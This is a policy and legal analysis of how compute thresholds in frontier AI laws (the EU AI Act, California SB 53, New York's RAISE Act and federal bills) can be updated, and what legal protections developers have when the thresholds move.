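*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which advised Governor Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047, recommends a way to update thresholds and, if necessary, to replace training compute with another measure. Its principle on thresholds leaves open whether an agency or the legislature should do this, so it is compatible with both the power that SB 53 first gave the attorney general and the annual recommendations that replaced that power.

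Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo, in comments that LawAI published as their own views, call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They mistakenly say that the final SB 1047 provided only for inflation adjustments; the bill let a state agency set the compute figure from 2027. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* is more cautious about delegation. It acknowledges that agencies act faster and have more expertise, but argues that a statute, though it takes effort to pass, provides democratic legitimacy and protection from legal challenges. It suggests that Congress could write a general definition and let an agency keep a more detailed one up to date.

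### Whether the premises hold

The first premise is true if the threshold is meant to cover the largest models. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs become ten times larger in about 17 months. But a law's purpose changes more slowly, and the same facts can support a higher or lower threshold depending on that purpose.

A legislature can also choose a test that needs updating less often. A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argues that regulators would probably find it hard to keep the criteria for regulating models up to date, and proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models instead. But small firms can also build influential and risky models, so Bommasani and colleagues generally advise against thresholds based only on the developer.

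The second premise is not always true. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, according to another Carnegie Endowment (2025) article, and had rewritten the Act's definition of a frontier model by the following March, through a bill that took 78 days. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). This law, which amended many parts of the AI Act, took just over eight months, compared with an estimated six to seven months for a delegated act changing one number.

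Both legislatures had unusual reasons to act quickly. New York's leaders had already agreed on the terms, and the EU wanted to postpone duties that were due to begin in August. Without a deadline, changing a disputed threshold could take years. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows no action in Congress on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill since it was introduced and referred to committee on the same day in September 2025. The premise should therefore be that legislatures often fail to act within months when they disagree or have other priorities.

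Agencies have the same problem. The Commission has had the power to change the EU threshold for 28 months and has not used it, despite requests from governments and its own outside experts' advice to raise the figure. A federal rule under the FRONTIER Act would probably take 15 to 26 months, far longer than New York's amendment took. Delegation removes the need for a vote, but it does not make officials treat the threshold as urgent. A statutory deadline would help, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that Congress can impose one on an agency.

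The third premise depends on staff and access to information. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission faced criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. California assigned its Department of Technology to recommend updates, and the department's existing duties include approving and overseeing the state's own IT projects. Either body could still succeed, but a legislature does not give an agency expertise just by assigning it the task.

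Even if all three premises were true, they would not show that regulators should set the number. An agency that knows the facts could recommend a number and leave the vote to legislators, as California's department must do. The argument for delegation works only if legislators would also ignore good advice or act on it too late. California will provide the first test of this when its department reports.

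### The case against delegation

Choosing the number means weighing companies' costs against public protection, and people who agree on the facts can still reasonably disagree about that. If legislators choose it, voters know whom to hold responsible. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that an overly broad power would let "unelected agency officials" decide which models to regulate. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* acknowledges that the attorney general's authority in an early version of SB 53 would have let the law keep up with technology, but adds that it would have given that office "a ton of power" over developers.

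In his Gundy dissent, Justice Gorsuch objected more broadly that the framers of the Constitution made lawmaking difficult in order to protect liberty. On this view, the slowness of legislatures does not justify bypassing them.

Congress can still expressly delegate definitions to agencies after *Loper Bright*, so Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) goes too far when it says that policymakers can no longer leave definitions to agencies.

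The best reply to the democratic objection is that legislators can make the political choice in words and leave the agency to find the number. Arnold and Bernardo recommend a purpose clause that limits future updates. Under one of their examples, the regulator would exclude models that it "confidently believes pose little or no material risk". The word "confidently" settles a disputed policy question by keeping models under the law when their risk is in doubt. SB 53 also has a purpose clause, but it guides only advice. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the definitions should reflect technological developments and continue to cover well-resourced developers at the frontier.

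Regulators also differ in how directly they answer to voters. An early version of SB 53 would have given the power to California's attorney general, who is elected. The FRONTIER Act would give it to an Under Secretary, who would answer to voters only through the President.

An agency may also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it regulates. These companies have the most to gain from a favourable threshold and know the most about the technology, while the public pays little attention to a technical rule. But companies influence legislators too. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and three other business groups said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among the changes made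 to address opponents' concerns. Unlike a legislature, an agency has to publish its evidence and give reasons that a court can review when it changes the number.

An example from banking shows how both a legislature and an agency can weaken a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues cite the US rule that gives extra scrutiny to banks with at least $250 billion in assets. Congress first set the threshold at $50 billion in 2010. In 2018, after lobbying by mid-sized banks, Congress raised it to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. The Fed then loosened its rules for many of those banks. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $210 billion in assets, failed in March 2023, and the Fed's own review partly blamed the lighter rules and weaker supervision.

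A new administration may also redirect an agency. President Trump ended Biden's 10^26 reporting threshold on his first day back in office, and if a statute let an agency raise its threshold, a future administration could use that power to exempt most developers. This objection conflicts with the complaint that agencies do not answer to voters, because an agency that raises the threshold after voters elect a president who promised lighter regulation is responding to the election. The danger is instead a change that defeats the statute's purpose, and a clear purpose clause gives courts a way to stop it.

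The case for delegation is stronger when the threshold triggers only publication and reporting duties, provided that the statute states its purpose, limits the range and sets a deadline for each review. A mistake then does relatively little harm, and the agency can correct it. The case is much weaker when the threshold determines who needs permission to build or release a model.

### Approval by Congress

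Under section 3 of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a new definition proposed by the Secretary of Energy takes effect only once "a joint resolution approving the rule is enacted into law". Both houses of Congress must pass the resolution, and the President must normally sign it.

The Secretary could propose replacing training compute with a capability test, which the Under Secretary could not do under the FRONTIER Act. But the bill does not guarantee a vote on the proposal, so either house could block it by doing nothing, and a minority of senators could filibuster it. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring a vote within, say, 60 days and limiting debate.

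Congressional approval suits this bill because it imposes severe duties. Developers above the threshold would have to join a federal testing programme and hand over materials on request, which could include code, training data and model weights. They could not release a model without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The Center for AI Policy's draft also restricts who may develop AI, but it would let an administrator move the thresholds without a congressional vote.

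### Why one house cannot object alone

In the EU, the Parliament or the Council can stop a delegated act by objecting. INS v. Chadha (1983) rules out that arrangement in the United States. The case concerned a law that let the Attorney General suspend deportations and let either house of Congress cancel a suspension. An immigration judge used the Attorney General's power to suspend the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa, and the House of Representatives cancelled the suspension in 1975.

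The Supreme Court held that the House's vote was a legislative act because it changed the legal rights of people outside Congress. The Constitution requires both houses to pass legislation and present it to the President. The House had acted alone, so its vote was invalid. Two weeks later, the Court also affirmed a ruling against a veto that both houses could use without involving the President.

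The same reasoning would apply to a compute threshold. If an agency raised the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 and the Senate alone cancelled the increase, developers whose training compute fell between the two figures would owe duties again. The Senate's vote would have changed their legal rights without involving the House or the President.

Justice White argued in dissent that without the veto, Congress must either write laws in hopeless detail or hand its power to agencies. Legislators face much the same choice with compute thresholds. But as Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, pointed out in 1984, a law requiring Congress to approve an agency's changes gives it most of the power it lost with the veto. Since both houses must approve a change, either can block it by not voting for it.

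A law that lets Congress disapprove a change is much weaker because, as with arms sales, the President can veto the disapproval. Drafters should also avoid adding a one-house veto as a symbolic safeguard. In Chadha, the Supreme Court struck down such a veto but left the Attorney General's power in place, so an AI agency might likewise keep its power without that check.

### Expiry dates and indexing

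An expiry date forces legislators to look at a law again, but its effect depends on what happens if they do nothing. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Commission's power over the EU threshold renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes it.

Congress could instead make only the agency's change expire. A new threshold of 10^27 might apply for two years, after which the threshold would return to 10^26 unless Congress confirmed the change. This would satisfy Chadha because the original statute, not a later vote by one house, would end the change. But it would make planning harder for developers.

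Automatic indexing removes the decision altogether. US merger law requires companies to notify the government before large deals. The minimum deal size stayed at $15 million from 1976 until Congress raised it to $50 million in 2000 and tied later changes to gross national product (GNP):

new threshold = $50 million × (latest GNP ÷ GNP in the 2003 fiscal year)

By 2026 the formula had raised the figure to $133.9 million, an increase of 4% to 5% a year. The formula works because government statisticians measure GNP, no merging company can influence it much, and it changes slowly.

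Training compute has no comparable official index, and it grows much faster. If the formula assumed fivefold annual growth when the true rate was fourfold, after three years the threshold would be almost double what it should be. Indexing works better for revenue and cost tests, and SB 1047 used it for its dollar amounts.

The table compares the devices as Congress might apply them to an agency's new threshold.

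| Device | If Congress does nothing | Allowed in the US? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by joint resolution | The old threshold stays | Yes |
| Objection by one house | The new threshold applies | No |
| Disapproval by joint resolution | The new threshold applies | Yes |
| Expiry of the agency's change | The new threshold applies, then lapses | Yes |
| Indexing | The threshold follows the formula | Yes |

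*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes another way to change which models a law covers without changing the number. Under US chemicals law, a substance counts as "new" if it is missing from a list the EPA keeps up to date. A similar AI law could cover only models whose abilities regulators do not yet understand, so models would leave the class as they became familiar. Deciding when a model was familiar enough would give an agency at least as much discretion as choosing a number.

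## What a movable threshold means for the developers it binds

Developers usually ask for stable rules, but under a law with a compute threshold, that could mean a stable threshold, a stable set of covered firms, or stable duties for those firms. Keeping the threshold fixed often makes the set of covered firms less stable.

### A fixed number and a growing class

The number of public models above a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP is likely to rise from two in April 2025 to 81 by the end of 2028, according to the median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The number of firms with such models will grow more slowly, because one company often has several.

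The same paper finds that the number of models covered each year would be much steadier if the threshold moved with the frontier. If a law covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

A fixed threshold can also come to cover a company that has not moved closer to the frontier. Suppose the largest training runs now use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, as the trend suggests, and keep growing fivefold a year. A company that always trains with one hundredth as much compute is now at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and will pass a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about five months.

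| Change | Number | Firms covered | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs grow and nobody amends the law | Same | More | Same |
| A regulator raises the threshold in step with the largest runs | Higher | About the same | Same |
| New York's office adds a reporting requirement | Same | Same | More |

A movable threshold matters most to developers within roughly a factor of ten of it, because a change could subject them to regulation or exempt them while they are still developing a model. A developer far above the threshold cares a great deal about the duties that apply there but has little reason to care about the number, since no plausible increase would exempt that developer.

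Developers can plan for a threshold change if they know about it in advance. Erben and colleagues report that companies plan their computing infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training and settle the final configuration in the last two weeks. They suggest that regulators could set a minimum period between threshold adjustments, with an emergency procedure for unexpected breakthroughs.

### What American law protects

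An American agency normally cannot apply a new rule to the past. In Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital (1988), the health department had changed how it calculated payments to hospitals under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. A court struck down the change because the department had skipped notice and comment. The department reissued it in 1984, backdated it to 1981 and demanded more than $2 million back from seven hospitals. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the hospitals, holding that an agency can make retroactive rules only if Congress expressly authorizes them.

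An agency that lowered a compute threshold could not penalise a developer for having published no safety framework the year before. It could require a framework from then on, even for a model the developer had already trained. Justice Scalia explained in his Bowen concurrence that a rule may change the future consequences of past actions, though a court may still strike it down if the result is unreasonable.

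The agency must also consider how people have relied on the old rule. FCC v. Fox requires a fuller explanation when an earlier policy has created "serious reliance interests". In DHS v. Regents of the University of California (2020), the Supreme Court applied this to DACA, a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2017 without properly considering that recipients had enrolled in degrees, started careers and bought homes. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this omission helped make the decision arbitrary.

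The government had argued that nobody could rely on DACA, because it granted protection for only two years at a time and promised no permanent rights. The Court answered that these facts might weaken the reliance interests, but the agency had to consider those interests first. The same would apply to a threshold that an agency reviews every two years. A developer could not claim that the number was permanent, but the agency would still have to consider developers who had planned around it. It might phase in a lower threshold, or explain why the danger was too urgent for a phase-in.

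Legislatures have more freedom than agencies. In Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made coal companies pay benefits to miners who had left the industry before Congress passed it. Congress needs only a rational reason to impose such a cost in a civil law, though the Court has occasionally found the burden too severe. Congress also does not have to take public comments or discuss whether anyone relied on the old rule. A threshold that only a legislature can change may move less often, but developers have less legal protection when it does. Developers also had almost no legal protection when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

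### What EU law protects

The EU law principle of legal certainty requires rules to be clear and their effects predictable. A new rule normally cannot take effect before it is published, but it can apply immediately to the future effects of an existing situation. A developer therefore has no general right to keep the threshold that applied when it began training.

The principle of legitimate expectations gives further protection, but only to someone who has received precise and unconditional assurances from the authorities. In Mulder (120/86, 1988), the European Community had paid dairy farmers to stop selling milk for five years. When a Dutch farmer wanted to start again, he could not get a quota because he had sold no milk in the year used to calculate it. The Court of Justice ruled in his favour because the Community had encouraged him to stop and then penalised him for doing so.

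A developer would rarely have such a strong case. Article 51(3) and Recital 111 warn that the threshold will change, and the Court expects a careful business to take such warnings into account. A written assurance from the AI Office about a particular model would strengthen its case, but a general statement that the Commission had no current plans to change the number would not.

The importer in Sofrimport (C-152/88, 1990) was in a position closer to that of a developer in the middle of a training run. The Commission suspended imports of Chilean apples while the French company's shipment was already at sea, and the Court annulled the suspension as it applied to goods in transit. But the underlying regulation expressly required the Commission to take account of such goods, and the AI Act has no similar clause for models in training.

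Developers therefore depend heavily on transition periods. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council gave providers four months to begin marking the output of generative AI systems as artificial if those systems were already on the market on 2 August 2026. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules for them begin to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Article 51(3) does not require a transition period for a new compute threshold, although the Commission could delay the date when a delegated act applies.

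### A threshold raised halfway through training

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in the EU after a five-month training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Halfway through, the EU threshold rises from 10^25 to 10^26. If the run proceeds at a constant rate, it uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day:

| Point in the run | Compute used | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | 0 | The developer estimates the total and notifies the Commission within two weeks |
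| Day 50 | 10^25 FLOP | The presumption applies |
| Day 75 | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | The threshold rises and the presumption ends |
| Day 150 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Training ends |

A developer must give notice early because it knows from its plan that it will pass the threshold. Under the guidelines, the European Commission expects the developer to estimate the compute to two significant figures and describe how it reached the estimate.

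The systemic-risk duties, which include assessing and reducing the model's risks and protecting it against theft, begin by day 50 at the latest. The Commission may expect some of this work sooner, because it dates a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run. A duty to notify before training ends would make little sense if every duty began at release, though a developer might object that the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, which it has not yet done. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models that companies never release publicly.

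On day 75, the presumption stops applying, but the developer is not exempt. If the model's capabilities matched those of the most advanced models, it would remain a systemic-risk model and the developer would keep all its duties. At 3 × 10^25 FLOP that is very unlikely, so the systemic-risk duties would almost certainly end. The Act has no procedure for leaving the class this way, so a careful developer would ask the Commission to confirm the model's status in writing before dismantling its safeguards.

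The ordinary duties for general-purpose models still apply, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The developer must also keep tracking the model's training compute, because another 7 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning would bring the model up to the new threshold.

If the developer failed to notify before the run, raising the threshold later would probably not protect it from a fine. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives offenders the benefit of a lighter penalty introduced after the offence. But in Clergeau (C-115/17, 2018), the Court of Justice allowed the conviction of exporters who had made false declarations to get beef subsidies, even though later rules made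 the same beef eligible. The rules had changed for economic reasons, not because lawmakers had become more tolerant of false declarations. A higher compute threshold would likewise reflect new technology, not a more relaxed view of failing to notify.

The Commission could still designate the model under Article 51(1)(b) of the current Act. It would probably wait until training ended, because an unfinished model has no users and few final test results. Designation would restore the systemic-risk duties.

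Because of the three-month objection period, this developer would normally have known about the new threshold before it began training, but it could not have relied on the number until the period ended.

### A threshold lowered after release

Suppose the Commission lawfully lowers the threshold from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A company released a model trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP in March 2026 and still offers it in the EU.

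The company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks. When the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, the Commission set the same deadline for systemic-risk models that developers had trained or were training but had not yet released. The company could argue in its notification that its model is far behind the frontier, and would have a very good case. Until the Commission agreed, the company would have to assess the model's risks, reduce them where possible and report serious incidents.

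Some of these duties are difficult to perform late. If the company released the model a year ago, it can no longer assess it before release. If it published the weights, it cannot add safeguards to copies that other people have downloaded. The Commission would have to accept an assessment of the model in its current state, since EU law does not require the impossible. In the 2025 guidelines, it excused providers of older models from retraining them where they could not undo past actions, provided that they disclosed and justified the omission.

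The existing transition period for models released before August 2025 would not help this company. It would barely help even the providers of those models, because it ends in August 2027 and a new threshold would probably not apply before that summer.

In California, only the legislature could lower the threshold. If it chose 3 × 10^25 operations, a company that had trained a single model with 5 × 10^25 operations would become a frontier developer when the new law took effect, because SB 53 covers anyone who "has trained" such a model. The company would then have to report critical safety incidents and, if its revenue exceeded $500 million, publish a safety framework. It would have to publish a transparency report for the old model only if it released a substantially modified version, because SB 53 requires that report when a developer deploys a new or modified model.

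Lowering a threshold is harder on developers than raising one, because they can stop performing a duty immediately but need time to hire safety staff, secure their systems and test a model. A six-month transition period for existing models would be reasonable, though incident reporting should begin immediately.

### The dispute over the start of the high-risk duties

The EU recently considered a different movable rule in the AI Act. The duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for some systems and a year later for others. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late.

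In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that the duties begin only after it confirmed that enough support was available. They would have started 6 months after that decision for systems in sensitive fields such as employment, and 12 months after for AI in regulated products. Without a decision, they would have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

The Commission said that the support might include harmonised standards, common specifications and its own guidelines, but it did not say how much of each was enough. It could have decided that its own guidelines were sufficient. If the Commission had decided on 1 September 2026, a company making recruitment software would have faced a start date of 1 March 2027. If it had never decided, the start date would have been nine months later.

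*EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act's key duties* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that member states objected that the plan lacked clear criteria and predictability and gave national authorities too small a role. Governments that wanted a delay also had concerns, and some asked what would happen if the standards were still not ready under the new timetable, or if the amendment did not pass before August 2026.

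The final regulation dropped the Commission's decision and kept the two latest dates as fixed dates. The Act will therefore take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Fixed dates make planning easier, but the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. Recital 40 addresses this risk only with an instruction to the Commission to have the support ready in time.

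Fixing the dates by legislation also caused uncertainty. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin reported, six days before the first duties would have begun. Companies could follow the negotiations and guess the outcome, but the original date remained the law until the institutions finished.

The objection to vague criteria also applies to Article 51(3), which lets the Commission change the compute threshold "when necessary", but the legislators kept that wording. One good reason to treat the two powers differently is that Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act, whereas the Commission's finding on standards would have been a simple decision. The threshold also affects far fewer companies. Still, the dispute suggests that governments will accept a movable rule more readily if the Commission says in advance what evidence would lead to a change.

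### When only one government moves its number

Most large developers offer their models in many countries, so they are still subject to the other jurisdictions' laws when one changes its threshold. The table shows which compute thresholds a model would exceed as the EU raises its own, if the three American states keep theirs. It leaves out South Korea, where the further criteria also matter, and assumes that Illinois's law has taken effect.

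| Training compute | EU at 10^25 | EU at 10^26 | EU at 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | EU | None | None |
| 2 × 10^26 | EU and three states | EU and three states | Three states |
| 10^27 | EU and three states | EU and three states | EU and three states |

If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, the smallest model would no longer exceed any of the thresholds. A later increase to 5 × 10^26 would free the middle model from the EU's presumption, but all three state laws would still apply to it.

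The developer might save very little by leaving one regime. Suppose the safety work that all four regimes require costs $5 million a year, and each regime's own forms and reports add $500,000, for a total of $7 million. Leaving the EU regime would save $500,000, or about 7%, because the developer would still have to do the common work for the states. The saving would be larger if the EU's duties were much stricter than the states'.

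A decrease has a much larger effect. For a developer active everywhere, the common work begins at the lowest threshold:

effective threshold = lowest threshold among the places where the developer offers its model

If one state lowered its compute threshold to 10^25 while every other jurisdiction used 10^26, it would bring many more models worldwide under safety duties. A government can therefore achieve much of the added protection it wants alone, but it needs others to follow if it wants to reduce the burden on developers. A developer could avoid the strictest law by withdrawing its model from that market, but leaving a market as large as the EU or California is rarely worthwhile.

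Using the same compute threshold would not remove every difference between the EU and state laws. The EU counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data as training compute, while the state laws leave this unclear, so a model just above 10^26 in the EU might be just below it in New York.

### Borrowing another government's number

Governments could keep their thresholds aligned by referring to one another's. New York might define a frontier model as any model above "the threshold in federal law". This phrase could mean the federal number on the day New York passed its law, or the federal number as later changed.

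Referring to another law's existing number is legally safer than adopting its future numbers too, but the reference goes out of date as easily as a number written into the statute. Adopting future numbers keeps the laws aligned but lets another government decide whom the law covers. Under such a reference, if a federal official raised the federal threshold to 10^27, New York's law would stop covering some developers. No one in New York would have made that decision, and the state's voters could not hold the official responsible.

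State constitutions may restrict statutes that incorporate other laws by reference. New York's generally forbids a statute to apply an existing law merely by referring to it, though courts read the ban narrowly. In 1959 the state amended its constitution so that income tax law could follow future changes in the federal definition of income, and Illinois's constitution has a similar provision. Neither provision mentions other subjects, so a challenger could argue that a compute threshold cannot follow future changes in federal law.

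Congress has more freedom to write laws that automatically adopt another government's future changes. In United States v. Sharpnack (1958), the Supreme Court upheld a law that applies state criminal law, including future changes, on federal land such as military bases. The Court reasoned that Congress had itself chosen to follow local law in those places. That reasoning would be much harder to extend to a federal threshold that followed the EU's number, because the European Commission would be determining the duties of American companies throughout the United States.

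A state can get most of the benefit with less legal risk by requiring its own agency to consider every federal change within, say, 60 days. The agency would adopt the federal number only if it served the state law's purpose, and would publish its reasons. Developers would face two different numbers for a few months, but an official accountable to the state would have made the decision.
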